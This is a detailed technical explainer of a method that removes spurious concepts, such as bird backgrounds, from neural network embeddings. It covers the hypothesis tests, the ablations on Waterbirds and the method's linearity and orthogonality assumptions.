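Holstege and colleagues give the maximum number of joint fits as d_mt × d_sp, the product of the dimensions of the two subspaces. That would be one fit for the toy data, but the trace above has four. The product leaves out the fits whose candidates fail, which JSE needs in order to stop. If every pass finds d_mt main-task directions, the full count is (d_mt + 1)(d_sp + 1). With five directions of each kind, there are 36 fits rather than 25. Each fit trains only two linear classifiers, so the total computation is still small compared with training a network.

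Holstege and colleagues have made their code public and list the settings they used:

- They subtract the training-set mean from every embedding before fitting.
- Gradient descent uses batches of 128 examples and a momentum of 0.9, which means that each step carries over 90% of the previous one.
- Training lasts at most 50 passes through the data. It stops earlier if the loss on the validation set hasn't improved for five passes, and they keep the weights with the lowest validation loss.
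- For Waterbirds, they draw batches in which half the images have a water background when they run JSE, and batches in which half the birds are waterbirds when they train the final classifier.

The learning rate (the size of the steps) and the weight decay (the penalty on large weights) are chosen by the validation loss of the first pair of directions, counting both labels equally. For Waterbirds, both values are 0.001. The values are chosen at an agreement rate of 0.9 and reused at the other rates.

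The validation set has the same agreement rate as the training set, so JSE doesn't require a separate set of uncorrelated data. It does need both labels for the examples it uses to estimate the directions.

### Three variations on Waterbirds

Holstege and colleagues tried two changes to the algorithm. One swaps the loops, so that the inner loop removes spurious directions and the outer loop collects main-task directions. The other leaves the loops alone but changes the final projection to keep only the main-task subspace, instead of deleting the spurious one. It replaces z with V_mt V_mtᵀz, where the columns of V_mt are the main-task directions. This also discards every direction that JSE assigned to neither subspace.

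The table gives accuracy in percent on test data with an agreement rate of 0.5, averaged over five runs. The columns are the agreement rates in training.

| | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard JSE, average | 89.7 | 90.6 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Swapped loops, average | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 90.6 | 89.7 |
| Main-task subspace only, average | 89.9 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 90.3 | 90.3 |
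| Standard JSE, worst group | 87.6 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.8 |
| Swapped loops, worst group | 87.8 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| Main-task subspace only, worst group | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 86.9 |

The largest gap between a variant and standard JSE is 1.4 points, in worst-group accuracy with swapped loops at a rate of 0.6. The standard error of that variant's result is 1.6 points, so the gap could easily be noise. Only one of the twenty differences exceeds two standard errors, and only slightly. It is the 0.9-point drop in worst-group accuracy at a rate of 0.9 when the classifier keeps only the main-task subspace. We would expect about one such difference in twenty by chance.

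Keeping only the main-task subspace discards the directions that JSE left unassigned. Discarding them hardly changed average accuracy, so they held little information about the birds that wasn't already in the main-task directions. Worst-group accuracy didn't clearly improve either, which suggests that they held little of the background information that the classifier was using.

Holstege and colleagues suggest keeping only the main-task subspace when it has far fewer dimensions than the spurious subspace, because the final classifier then has fewer weights to estimate. Deleting the spurious subspace is the natural choice when the aim is to remove one concept and keep the rest of the embedding.

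The third variation is whether to reduce the embedding before running JSE. In their main experiments, Holstege and colleagues use principal component analysis to reduce the ResNet-50 embedding from 2,048 numbers to 300, keeping the perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most. With 4,775 training images, each joint fit then estimates 602 weights and offsets instead of 4,098. They also ran JSE on all 2,048 numbers, at agreement rates from 0.5 to 0.9, and found little or no difference in average or worst-group accuracy. The reduction mainly saves computation here, though they expect it to help accuracy when examples are scarce and the embedding is very large. On other data, it could discard a task feature that varies little, because principal component analysis ignores the labels.

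## Which statistical tests decide where a direction belongs?

JSE accepts a candidate direction v as spurious only if v predicts y_sp better than a constant guess does and better than it predicts y_mt. For a main-task direction, the two labels are swapped. Holstege and colleagues check each requirement with a hypothesis test on cross-entropy, and the nested loops run these tests on every new candidate.

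### From criteria to hypotheses

The tests use only how far each embedding lies along v, which is the single number v·z. Two small logistic regressions turn this number into predictions:

p(y_sp = 1) = σ(γ_sp(v·z) + b_sp)

p(y_mt = 1) = σ(γ_mt(v·z) + b_mt)

JSE fits the slopes γ and the offsets b on the training data and computes the losses on the validation data. The constant guess is a logistic regression with an offset but no slope, so it gives every image the same probability.

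The "constant-guess test" compares the loss from v with the loss from the constant guess. The "label-comparison test" takes the loss on y_sp minus the loss on y_mt, both predicted from v. The null hypothesis is that the mean difference is zero in the constant-guess test and Δ in the label-comparison test, where Δ is an offset that is normally zero. The alternatives are one-sided:

| Candidate | Constant-guess test | Label-comparison test |
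|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Loss on y_sp is lower than the constant guess's | Loss on y_sp minus loss on y_mt is below Δ |
| Main-task | Loss on y_mt is lower than the constant guess's | Loss on y_sp minus loss on y_mt is above Δ |

Each test uses the 5% level, so JSE requires a t-statistic below −1.645 in three of the four cells and above +1.645 in the fourth, the label-comparison test for a main-task candidate.

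Holstege and colleagues describe the criteria in terms of accuracy but test cross-entropy. The two measures can give different results, because a direction can lower cross-entropy by making correct predictions more confident without correcting any wrong ones.

### The test statistic

The tests give equal weight to the four groups formed by the two labels. Let n_g be the number of validation images in group g, d̄_g the mean difference in loss in that group, and s_g the standard deviation of the differences. The weighted mean is

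d̄_w = (d̄₁ + d̄₂ + d̄₃ + d̄₄) / 4

If the images are independent draws, each group mean has variance σ_g²/n_g, where σ_g is the true standard deviation, and the variances of the four means add up. Dividing the sum of the means by 4 divides its variance by 16. Putting s_g in place of the unknown σ_g gives the estimated variance

V = (1/16) (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ + s₃²/n₃ + s₄²/n₄)

and the test statistic is

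t = (d̄_w − Δ) / √V

The constant-guess test uses zero in place of Δ. Both losses in a difference come from the same image, so s_g accounts for any correlation between them.

By the central limit theorem, each group mean is approximately normal when its group is large. A sum of independent normal variables is also normal, so t approximately follows the standard normal distribution if the null hypothesis is true. The group sizes are random, which makes the true variance slightly larger. Holstege and colleagues show with a Taylor expansion that this extra variance shrinks faster than the rest as the sample grows. For a group expected to hold 60 of 1,200 images, it adds about 1.6% to the variance of the group mean.

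The paper's formulas for t divide by V instead of the standard error √V. This looks like a slip, because only division by √V gives the standard normal limit derived in the paper. Implementations of the tests should use √V.

### A worked example

Suppose a validation set has 1,200 images and an agreement rate of 0.9. The invented numbers below are for a label-comparison test of a spurious candidate, with Δ = 0:

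| Group | Images | Mean difference | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 540 | +0.02 | 0.3 |
| Landbird on water | 60 | −0.30 | 1.0 |
| Waterbird on land | 60 | −0.25 | 1.0 |
| Waterbird on water | 540 | +0.01 | 0.3 |

The equally weighted mean is (0.02 − 0.30 − 0.25 + 0.01)/4 = −0.13. The variance is

V = (1/16) (0.09/540 + 1/60 + 1/60 + 0.09/540) = 0.0021

so the standard error is 0.046 and t = −0.13/0.046 ≈ −2.83. This is below −1.645, so v predicts the background significantly better than the bird. If v also passes the constant-guess test, JSE deletes it. Dividing by V instead of √V would have given about −62, and with that formula even a mean difference of −0.004 would count as significant.

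A plain average over all 1,200 images instead gives a mean difference of −0.014 with a standard error of 0.0125, so t ≈ −1.12 and the test is inconclusive. The 1,080 matching images outweigh the 120 mismatched ones, which clearly favor the background.

Equal weighting is less precise than the plain average. Its standard error is almost four times as large, and 99% of V comes from the two small groups. It still gives the larger t-statistic here because the weighted mean is about nine times as large.

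### Why the mismatched images matter most

The label-comparison test asks which of two labels v predicts better, and images on which the labels agree say little about that. Suppose the two logistic regressions have the same slope and offset, so that both give an image the score s. If both labels are 1, the two losses are identical and the difference is zero. If y_sp = 1 and y_mt = 0, the difference is

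ln(1 + e^−s) − ln(1 + e^s) = −s

For the opposite mismatch, the difference is +s. A background direction gives positive scores to water images and negative scores to land images, so the difference is negative in both mismatched groups. In practice, the two regressions differ somewhat, so matching images also contribute a little.

Equal weighting also changes the constant-guess test. For example, a direction might identify the bird perfectly but contain no information about the background. At an agreement rate of 0.9 with balanced labels, a classifier using this direction would give the matching background a probability of 0.9. Its loss on y_sp would be 0.105 for matching images and 2.303 for mismatched ones. The plain average is 0.325, below the 0.693 of a constant guess, but the equally weighted average is 1.204, so the direction fails the test.

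In effect, the tests use only correlated data to estimate the losses on data in which the labels agree half the time. This removes the correlation between the labels, but not all of the correlation between the underlying features. In the toy data, z₂ still contains some information about y_sp after equal weighting, because higher values of z₂ go with higher values of z₁ inside each group. The label-comparison test is therefore still necessary.

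Holstege and colleagues compared the two kinds of average on Waterbirds. At high agreement rates, JSE with plain averages had lower overall and worst-group accuracy. Each result is an average over five runs. They changed the weighting in all the tests at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from each test.

### Labels of unequal difficulty

If the background is much easier to predict than the bird, even a bird direction can predict the background better than the bird, as in the earlier toy example with unequal slopes. The offset Δ in the label-comparison test corrects for this.

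Holstege and colleagues set Δ from the first pair of directions that the joint fit produces. They take the loss on y_sp predicted from v_sp, subtract the loss on y_mt predicted from v_mt, and average the result over the validation set with equal group weights. If the background is easier to predict, Δ is negative. A spurious candidate then has to predict the background better than the main-task label by more than the size of Δ, while a main-task candidate may predict the background slightly better.

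A little algebra shows what this does for the first pair. Write L(v → y) for the mean loss when v predicts y. The label-comparison test for v_sp examines

L(v_sp → y_sp) − L(v_sp → y_mt) − Δ = L(v_mt → y_mt) − L(v_sp → y_mt)

The losses on y_sp cancel, so the test now compares the two directions on the same label, checking whether v_mt predicts the bird better than v_sp does. The test for v_mt likewise checks whether v_sp predicts the background better than v_mt does.

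Holstege and colleagues tested this on toy data with slopes of 6 for y_sp and 2 for y_mt, instead of 3 for both. Average and worst-group accuracy fell when ρ reached 0.9 with Δ = 0, but not with the heuristic.

Numerical integration shows why. The table gives the expected cross-entropy at ρ = 0.9, using plain averages for simplicity:

| Direction | Loss on y_sp | Loss on y_mt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
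| z₁ (spurious) | 0.21 | 0.52 | −0.31 |
| z₂ (main-task) | 0.36 | 0.46 | −0.10 |

With Δ = 0, both directions count as spurious in a large enough sample, so JSE deletes the main-task feature just as INLP would. The heuristic sets Δ to 0.21 − 0.46 ≈ −0.26. The difference is below this value for z₁ and above it for z₂, so JSE assigns both correctly. Weighting the groups equally changes these numbers but not their order. With either kind of average, z₂ starts to predict y_sp better than y_mt at ρ ≈ 0.79, which fits the drop that Holstege and colleagues saw at 0.9.

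The correction works only if the first pair is roughly right. If v_sp and v_mt both mix background and bird, Δ measures the gap between two mixtures. JSE also estimates Δ from the same validation images, but the test treats it as known, so the standard error is not quite correct. Holstege and colleagues use Δ = 0 unless they state otherwise.

### Testing on new data

Economists have studied tests of this kind for decades as a way to compare forecasts. The Diebold–Mariano test, published in 1995, takes the difference between two forecasts' losses in each period and divides the mean difference by its standard error. JSE's tests have the same form but use independent images instead of time periods and add group weights. The label-comparison test differs more from the Diebold–Mariano test because it compares predictions of two different labels.

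*Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, a retrospective on the Diebold–Mariano test, objects that much of the later literature uses the test to compare models, although it was meant for comparing forecasts. It argues that there are simpler and more convincing ways to compare models, which use the full sample instead of holding some data back.

This objection is weaker for JSE, because JSE chooses v by searching the training data. Suppose a logistic regression uses 1,600 training examples to find its best direction among the 18 noise coordinates of the toy data. If that direction is tested on the same examples, the constant-guess statistic averages about −2.1 under the standard large-sample approximation, and roughly 90% of these pure noise directions would pass. A full-sample test would have to correct for this search, but a test on held-out data would not.

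A related test, introduced by Vuong (1989) in *Likelihood Ratio Tests for Model Selection and Non-nested Hypotheses*, has the same danger. It uses log-likelihood ratios to test whether two models are equally close to the truth. A difference between two cross-entropies for the same label is such a ratio, because cross-entropy is a negative log-probability. Shi (2015), in *A nondegenerate Vuong test*, found that the test can reject far too often when the two models make nearly the same predictions. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, a test at the 5% level rejected equality 31% of the time, even though the two models, one with 15 predictors and one with a single predictor, were equally good. One cause is a bias that depends on the difference in the number of parameters. Shi's figure does not carry over directly to JSE, because Vuong's test fits and compares the models on the same data.

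The directions and classifiers are also estimates, but this doesn't invalidate tests on new data. They are fixed after training, so the validation losses are independent draws with a well-defined mean. *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models* (Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht, 2024) reports an earlier result for squared-error loss. If the models are estimated only once, the Diebold–Mariano statistic with an ordinary sample variance has a standard normal limit even when the models overlap. Two models overlap if only predictors they share, or none at all, have predictive power. The limit can fail if researchers re-estimate the models as new data arrive, as forecasters often do. The paper solves that problem by adding a small random disturbance to the statistic, but JSE needs this less because it fits each candidate's classifiers only once.

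### Comparing a direction with a constant guess

The constant guess is a logistic regression with a slope of zero, so it is nested in the full model. If v carries no information, the best slope is zero, but the fitted slope will differ from zero by chance. The fitted classifier is then slightly worse on new data than the constant guess, so the expected difference in loss is positive, when it should be zero under the null hypothesis.

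Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, studied this problem for squared-error loss. In 48 sets of simulations where the extra predictors were useless, a test that should reject 10% of the time had a median rejection rate below 1%. They corrected this by subtracting the average squared difference between the two forecasts from the larger model's error, which raised the median rate to about 8%.

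Fitting a logistic regression to K useless coordinates with n training examples raises the expected cross-entropy by about K/(2n). In the toy data, this is 18/3,200, or about 0.006. With 400 validation examples, this increase raises the average t-statistic of a noise direction from 0 to about 1, so such a direction passes the test roughly 0.4% of the time instead of 5%. For Waterbirds embeddings reduced to 300 coordinates, with 4,775 training images, the increase would be about 0.03, though early stopping and weight decay should make it smaller.

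The constant-guess test therefore rarely accepts noise, but it can miss weak directions. Missing a weak spurious direction leaves part of the shortcut in the embedding. Missing a weak main-task direction can be worse because it ends the inner loop early. The spurious candidate is still perpendicular to the rejected main-task direction, because the same joint fit produced both, but it can overlap with further main-task directions that JSE has not yet found and projected out. Deleting the candidate may then remove some of the bird information along with the background.

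### Many tests on one validation set

JSE runs many tests without correcting for their number. The toy example with four joint fits has four main-task candidates and two spurious ones, so it needs 12 tests. With five directions of each kind, there would be 42 candidates and 84 tests. If those 84 tests were independent and every null hypothesis were true, about four would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

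JSE limits this problem by how it uses the tests. A candidate must pass both of its tests, so if either null hypothesis is true, the chance of accepting the candidate is at most 5%. Each loop also stops at its first failure. Once the outer loop has found all the real spurious directions and only noise remains, JSE can therefore accept a noise direction only if it accepts the first one, and the chance of that is again at most 5%. This holds even though the tests share validation images.

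However, stopping at the first failure makes missed directions more likely. If there are five real spurious directions and each independently has a 90% chance of passing, the chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%. A stricter correction for multiple testing would lower this further, so not using one seems reasonable here.

A more serious concern is that JSE also uses the same validation set to choose which weights each fit keeps and, for the image and text datasets, one of 20 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Both steps favour fits that happen to do well on those examples, which biases the constant-guess test towards accepting a candidate. The label-comparison test for v_sp has a similar bias, because the selection favours a low loss when v_sp predicts y_sp but not when it predicts y_mt.

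This bias works against the caution of the constant-guess test, and Holstege and colleagues do not measure it. It should matter little for a strong first direction and more for weak ones found later. Setting aside separate images for the tests would remove the bias but leave fewer mismatched images for each purpose.

### Small groups and mixed directions

The shortage of mismatched images is probably the main statistical weakness in practice. The Waterbirds validation set in these experiments has 1,199 images. If its groups had the same shares as in the standard training set, only about 14 images would show a waterbird on land, and these would receive a quarter of the total weight. If a classifier gave the true label of one such image a probability of 1%, the loss on that image would be 4.6. It would add 4.6/(14 × 4) = 0.08 to a weighted mean loss, compared with a whole effect of 0.13 in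 the worked example. The normal approximation is doubtful with so few images, especially because cross-entropy is occasionally large. JSE also needs at least two validation images in every group to compute the statistic.

A significant result also doesn't show that a direction is purely spurious. In the toy data, consider a direction tilted by an angle θ from z₁ towards z₂, v = (cos θ, sin θ). Its covariance with z₁ exceeds its covariance with z₂ by

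(1 − ρ)(cos θ − sin θ)

This is positive for every tilt below 45°, so any such direction predicts y_sp better than y_mt. A direction tilted by 30° would pass both tests in a large enough sample, although deleting it would remove part of the main-task feature. More validation data would worsen the problem in one respect, because even a tilt of 44° would eventually give a significant result.

The two labels also become harder to tell apart as the correlation grows, because the gap in covariance scales with 1 − ρ. As ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size.

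JSE therefore relies on the joint fit to keep the tilt small, and the tests are used only to decide whether to accept the result. The joint fit works well in the toy data at ρ = 0.8, where the tilt had a standard error of about 1.7°. For real embeddings, JSE could require a minimum margin in the label-comparison test as well as statistical significance. Each kind of candidate would need its own threshold for this margin. Δ can't provide both, because changing it makes the test stricter for one kind and more lenient for the other.

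## What must be true of the data for the split to be valid?

JSE's split is valid only if each label depends only on its own features, the network has kept both sets of features, each set occupies a linear subspace, the two subspaces are perpendicular, and all four combinations of labels occur. Only the last condition is easy to check. Holstege and colleagues leave tests of linearity and orthogonality to future work.

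### Each label depends only on its own features

Let x_mt be the parts of an image that show the bird and x_sp the parts that show the background. Holstege and colleagues assume that the labels and features have the joint distribution

p(y_mt | x_mt) p(y_sp | x_sp) p(x_mt, x_sp)

The third factor can take any form, so birds and backgrounds may be strongly correlated. The first two factors are restrictive. Given the bird's features, the background must add no information about y_mt.

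Annotators can break this assumption. If people labelling blurry photographs used the water in the background to guess that the bird was a gull, the main-task label y_mt would depend directly on the background, and the background direction would belong to both subspaces.

The origin of the correlation also matters. In the toy data, the features are correlated and each label then follows from its own feature. In Waterbirds, each background was instead chosen according to the bird's label. The factorisation still holds for the images, because a bird's appearance determines its type. It can fail for their embeddings, which determine the type less reliably, since even good classifiers get about one bird in ten wrong. Suppose the bird part of an embedding leaves the type at 50–50. With balanced labels and an agreement rate of 0.95, a water background raises the probability of a waterbird to 95%.

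### The embedding contains both features

Holstege and colleagues assume that the embedding has the same structure as the image, with one part that determines y_mt and another that determines y_sp. They stress that this may be false, because training can mix the features or drop one of them.

Some mixing of the two features is harmless. If one number in the embedding is bird plus background and another is bird minus background, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) recover them. But if the network outputs only the sum, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water can have the same embedding, and no projection can distinguish them. Holstege and colleagues suspect that the two concepts overlap in this way in BERT, a text model on which JSE did no better than the best older methods.

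A partial check is to train a linear classifier for the birds on data with equal-sized groups. High worst-group accuracy, like the 90.7% that Roder and Schweighofer reached by retraining only the last layer, shows that the embedding still contains usable bird information, but not that this information is orthogonal to the background information.

### Each feature lies in a linear subspace

This assumption allows for concepts that require several directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) gives the example of days and months, which language models can arrange in a circle. A circle lies in a plane, so representing it takes two directions.

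The subspace must also be one that JSE can find with linear classifiers. For example, a coordinate might be near 3 for oceans, −3 for lakes and 0 for forests. It determines whether y_sp is water or land, but if oceans and lakes are equally common, its mean is the same for both labels. Logistic regression then gives the coordinate no weight, so JSE never finds it. The final classifier is also linear, so it cannot use the coordinate as a shortcut, but the embedding still contains information about the background.

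### What identifies the directions

Suppose the logistic model is exactly right, so that p(y_sp = 1 | z) = σ(w·z + b), and the embeddings vary in every direction, so that their covariance matrix Σ is invertible. Then w is the only weight vector that minimizes the expected cross-entropy. The minimum is reached only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. Another classifier with weights w′ can give the same probabilities only if (w − w′)·z is constant, so its variance, (w − w′)ᵀΣ(w − w′), must be zero. Because Σ is invertible, this requires w′ = w.

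With unlimited data, each label therefore identifies its own direction at any correlation below 1, without assuming orthogonality. At ρ = 1 the two toy features are identical, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 3 predict y_sp equally well.

Statisticians call the general problem sufficient dimension reduction. The central subspace of a label is the smallest subspace that keeps all the information in z about that label. If the logistic model is right, this subspace is the single direction w, even for a concept as complex as a background.

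JSE can return several spurious directions even when y_sp depends on only one. Suppose y_sp depends only on water colour, and water texture is correlated with colour. After JSE deletes colour, texture still predicts y_sp better than it predicts y_mt, so it can pass the tests too. Deleting texture makes sense, because a bird classifier could also use it as a shortcut. But the number of directions JSE returns then doesn't equal the dimension of the central subspace.

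### When the logistic model is wrong

Real labels may not follow a logistic curve, but Li and Duan showed in 1989 that the regression still finds the right direction under two conditions. The label must depend on z only through one combination β·z, and the average of z among examples with the same β·z must be a linear function of β·z. *The linearity condition and adaptive estimation in single-index regressions* (2010) notes that this second condition, the linearity condition, holds for normal and other elliptically symmetric distributions, and approximately for many high-dimensional ones.

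Under these conditions the fitted weights equal cβ for some number c. *Simple response and predictor transformations to adjust for symmetric dependency* (2014) gives the result for least squares, where the weights are Σ⁻¹Cov(z, y), and notes that it extends to other estimators. The earlier convexity argument about equal class means also applies to logistic regression. Replacing each example's score with the average score among examples with the same β·z cannot raise the expected loss, and the averaged scores still come from a linear classifier, with weights proportional to β, because of the linearity condition.

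The toy embeddings are normally distributed, so the regression for y_sp would find the first axis even if the label followed a sharp step or another increasing curve. The result is useless if c = 0, as with the oceans and lakes above.

A trained classifier's embeddings often form one clump per group, and both conditions can then fail. Suppose z₁ averages 1.28 for water and −1.28 for land, z₂ averages the same values for waterbirds and landbirds, and each has independent normal noise with variance 1. Each coordinate then predicts its own label with 90% accuracy. If the labels agree in 90% of images, the average of z₂ at a given z₁ follows an S-shaped curve. The covariance with y_sp points along (1, 0.8), each coordinate has variance 2.64, and the covariance between the coordinates is 1.31. Fitting y_sp by least squares therefore gives weights proportional to (1.59, 0.80), a 27° tilt towards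 the bird coordinate that more data would not reduce.

Requiring the two directions to be orthogonal can offset this bias and also reduce the random tilt from a finite sample. If the spurious direction tilts towards the bird, the main-task direction must tilt away from the background by the same angle, whereas its own regression would tilt it towards the background. The two labels are equally hard to predict in this example, so these opposing effects cancel and a joint least-squares fit recovers both axes exactly.

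When one label is harder to predict than the other, the tilts don't fully cancel. Suppose the class means are ±2 for the background and ±1 for the bird. In separate least-squares fits, the background direction tilts 16° towards the bird feature, and the bird direction tilts 33° towards the background feature. The joint fit tilts the main-task direction about 14° towards the background and the spurious direction about 14° away from the bird. Deleting that spurious direction would leave part of the background in the embedding.

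### Perpendicular subspaces can be statistically dependent

Holstege and colleagues distinguish their assumption from the earlier assumption that the features are independent. The difference also matters in language models. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) splits an embedding into a concept subspace and its orthogonal complement, but the two parts remain statistically dependent because the preceding text influences both.

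Holstege and colleagues also offer a weaker version of the assumption. Even if the full subspaces are not perpendicular, JSE could find perpendicular parts of each, and in high dimensions these parts could contain most of the predictive information.

The weaker assumption does not guarantee that deleting the background directions removes the background completely. Suppose both subspaces have ten dimensions, and no direction in either is perpendicular to the whole of the other. If we take a part of each subspace so that the two parts are perpendicular, they can have at most ten dimensions in total, for example five background directions and five bird directions. Deleting those five background directions would leave the other five in the embedding, though this may matter little if the remaining directions are weak.

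### Angles depend on the coordinates

Any invertible matrix A gives another description of the same embeddings. Replacing z with Az and w with (A⁻¹)ᵀw leaves every score w·z the same, but generally changes the angle between two weight vectors.

Whitening the toy data is a simple case. With A = Σ^(−1/2), the dot product of the two new weight vectors is

w_spᵀ Σ w_mt

This is the covariance between the two classifiers' scores, and the cosine of the angle after whitening is their correlation. In the toy data, that correlation is ρ. The weight vectors (3, 0) and (0, 3) are perpendicular before whitening. After whitening, they are 36.9° apart at ρ = 0.8 and 25.8° apart at ρ = 0.9.

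Running JSE on the whitened data would therefore force the two directions to be perpendicular when they are not. At ρ = 0.8, the best perpendicular pair splits the error evenly between the two labels. In the original coordinates, the spurious score is then proportional to 2z₁ − z₂ and the main-task score to 2z₂ − z₁. After deleting the spurious direction, the final classifier could use only the main-task score, apart from noise. It would be about 78.2% accurate on uncorrelated test data, compared with 83.3% for JSE without whitening.

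Preprocessing is therefore part of the method, because it can change the angles between weight vectors. Holstege and colleagues use principal component analysis, which rotates the embedding and drops some directions. This preserves the angles between weight vectors within the directions it keeps. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation, a common step before fitting a regression, does not preserve these angles.

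The network's own coordinates are partly arbitrary too. In the last stage of a ResNet-50, doubling everything written to one channel and halving every weight that reads from it would leave all predictions unchanged. If the first of two channels were rescaled like this, the perpendicular weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) would become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), which are 127° apart. Yao and colleagues argue that a quantity that changes like this is a property of the parameterisation and not of the model. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise concludes that the geometry given by the ordinary dot product depends on such choices.

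### The causal inner product

Holstege and colleagues cite *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) in support of orthogonality. That paper starts from a language model in which the probability of the next word y after a text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the vector for the text and γ(y) is the vector for the word. Replacing γ with Aγ and λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves every probability unchanged. The training loss depends only on these probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product to other inner products.

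Park and colleagues instead use a causal inner product, under which all pairs of causally separable concepts are perpendicular. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without the other, as language and gender do in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". To find this product, they assume that separable concepts are uncorrelated among words drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives the resulting method, which whitens the word vectors with their own covariance matrix and then takes ordinary dot products.

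This supports JSE less than the citation suggests, because Park and colleagues define the inner product so that separable concepts are perpendicular, whereas JSE assumes that they already are under the ordinary one. The data used for whitening also matter. Park and colleagues sample from the vocabulary because, they note, separable concepts may well be correlated in ordinary text. Birds and backgrounds are similarly correlated in the Waterbirds training images, so the equivalent for JSE would be to whiten with images in which the two vary independently. This would change nothing in the toy data, because the covariance matrix at ρ = 0 is the identity.

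Orthogonal deletion also requires the direction in which a feature moves the embedding to match the weight direction of a classifier for that feature. Suppose that changing the background moves the embedding z along (1, 0), and changing the bird moves it along (0.26, 0.97), which is 75° away. A background classifier that ignores the bird needs weights along (0.97, −0.26). Projecting out this weight direction leaves only the direction (0.26, 0.97), along which a background change still moves the embedding 26% as far as a bird change that was originally the same size. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the movement and weight directions for the same feature can even be almost perpendicular. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, the two directions must nearly coincide, and the vectors for different features must be nearly perpendicular.

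### Are concepts perpendicular in practice?

In practice, unrelated concepts may be closer to orthogonal than the theory guarantees. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that they are nearly perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, even though the training loss does not determine that product.

Near-perpendicularity, however, is weak evidence of meaningful structure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* used other word lists to repeat the plots from follow-up work on the causal inner product. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions. Categories of random objects were also nearly perpendicular, and the pattern persisted with random, untrained word vectors. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.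 For d = 300, that standard deviation is 0.058, or about 3° either side of a right angle.

JSE can use directions that are orthogonal by chance, since it requires only that they be orthogonal. But the bird and background directions in a fine-tuned network are not random, because the same training on correlated data shaped both. If most of the variation lies in a few dimensions, the relevant d is also much smaller than 300, so even random directions would be less likely to be nearly orthogonal.

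*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a better reason to expect orthogonality in image embeddings. It proves that, under its conditions, linear classifiers can generalise to new combinations of concepts only if the embedding is a sum of one part per concept and the change produced by each concept is perpendicular to the changes produced by the others. This gives little reason to expect orthogonality in a network that needs JSE, because the theorem applies to networks that already generalise to new combinations. On Waterbirds, ordinary training fails to generalise to mismatched images.

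### True directions 75° apart

Holstege and colleagues tested JSE on data where the spurious-concept and main-task directions are not perpendicular. They kept the weights for y_sp at (3, 0) and changed those for y_mt from (0, 3) to about (0.63, 2.37), which reduced the angle between the two directions from 90° to 75°. In one run with 2,000 examples at ρ = 0.8, JSE returned a perpendicular pair that was slightly off both true directions. Over 100 runs per correlation, its accuracy was slightly lower than with perpendicular directions but still higher than that of the other removal methods, which removed part of the main-task direction even at ρ = 0.

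Numerical integration now gives a best possible accuracy of 80.8% on test data with ρ = 0. Deleting the true spurious direction exactly would lower this to 79.2%, because y_mt depends partly on z₁. If JSE instead divided the 15° discrepancy equally between its two vectors, accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 points, but the remaining embedding would keep 13% of z₁, so the higher accuracy would partly reflect less complete removal.

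The experiment covers only one mild violation of orthogonality, with one spurious-concept direction and one main-task direction. It doesn't show how JSE behaves when the directions are 45° apart, or when the subspaces overlap in many dimensions.

### Enough examples in which the features disagree

The last assumption, which JSE's tests require, is that all four groups have positive probability. If the two labels always agreed, swapping v_sp and v_mt would leave the joint loss unchanged, so it would be impossible to tell from the data which direction was the background.

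Positive probability is enough only with unlimited data. Holstege and colleagues varied the size of the toy dataset and the correlation ρ, and found that JSE separated the features less well when the sample was small and ρ was high. When z₁ and z₂ differ in only a few examples, a perpendicular pair of directions tilted away from the true pair can fit the training data equally well.

The large-sample formula for logistic regression quantifies this. The part of z₂ that z₁ does not determine has variance 1 − ρ², so the standard error of the tilt is proportional to

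1 / √(n(1 − ρ²))

where n is the number of training examples. Matching the precision of uncorrelated data takes 2.8 times as many examples at ρ = 0.8, 5.3 times as many at ρ = 0.9 and about 10 times as many at ρ = 0.95.

INLP got worse with more data in the same experiment. A rough calculation suggests that, at ρ = 0.1, INLP would detect the link between z₂ and y_sp, and so delete z₂, in about 1% of runs with 2,000 examples and roughly 40% of runs with 20,000. More data reduces JSE's errors in the toy data because they come from sampling noise, but INLP's errors come from its stopping rule.

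On Waterbirds, JSE's worst-group accuracy fell from 87.8% at an agreement rate of 0.9 to 83.3% at 0.95, where only about 240 of the 4,775 training images are mismatched. Holstege and colleagues again suspect sampling noise. Choosing backgrounds by label could also contribute, since a background becomes stronger evidence about an ambiguous bird as the agreement rate rises. Repeating the experiment with more images at the same rate would help separate the two explanations, because a larger sample would reduce only the noise.

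## How well does the split work in experiments?

On images with strongly correlated labels, JSE keeps accuracy on the hardest groups far higher than older removal methods do, but LEACE beats it on text. When the correlation is strong, giving more weight to rare training examples matches or beats JSE on all three real datasets without using subspaces.

### Three datasets and two networks

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and BERT on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They set the label agreement rate of the training data to between 0.5 and 0.9, or 0.95 in some comparisons. After fine-tuning, they removed the shortcut from the network's embeddings, trained a new linear classifier and tested it on data with an agreement rate of 0.5. Each result is an average over five runs.

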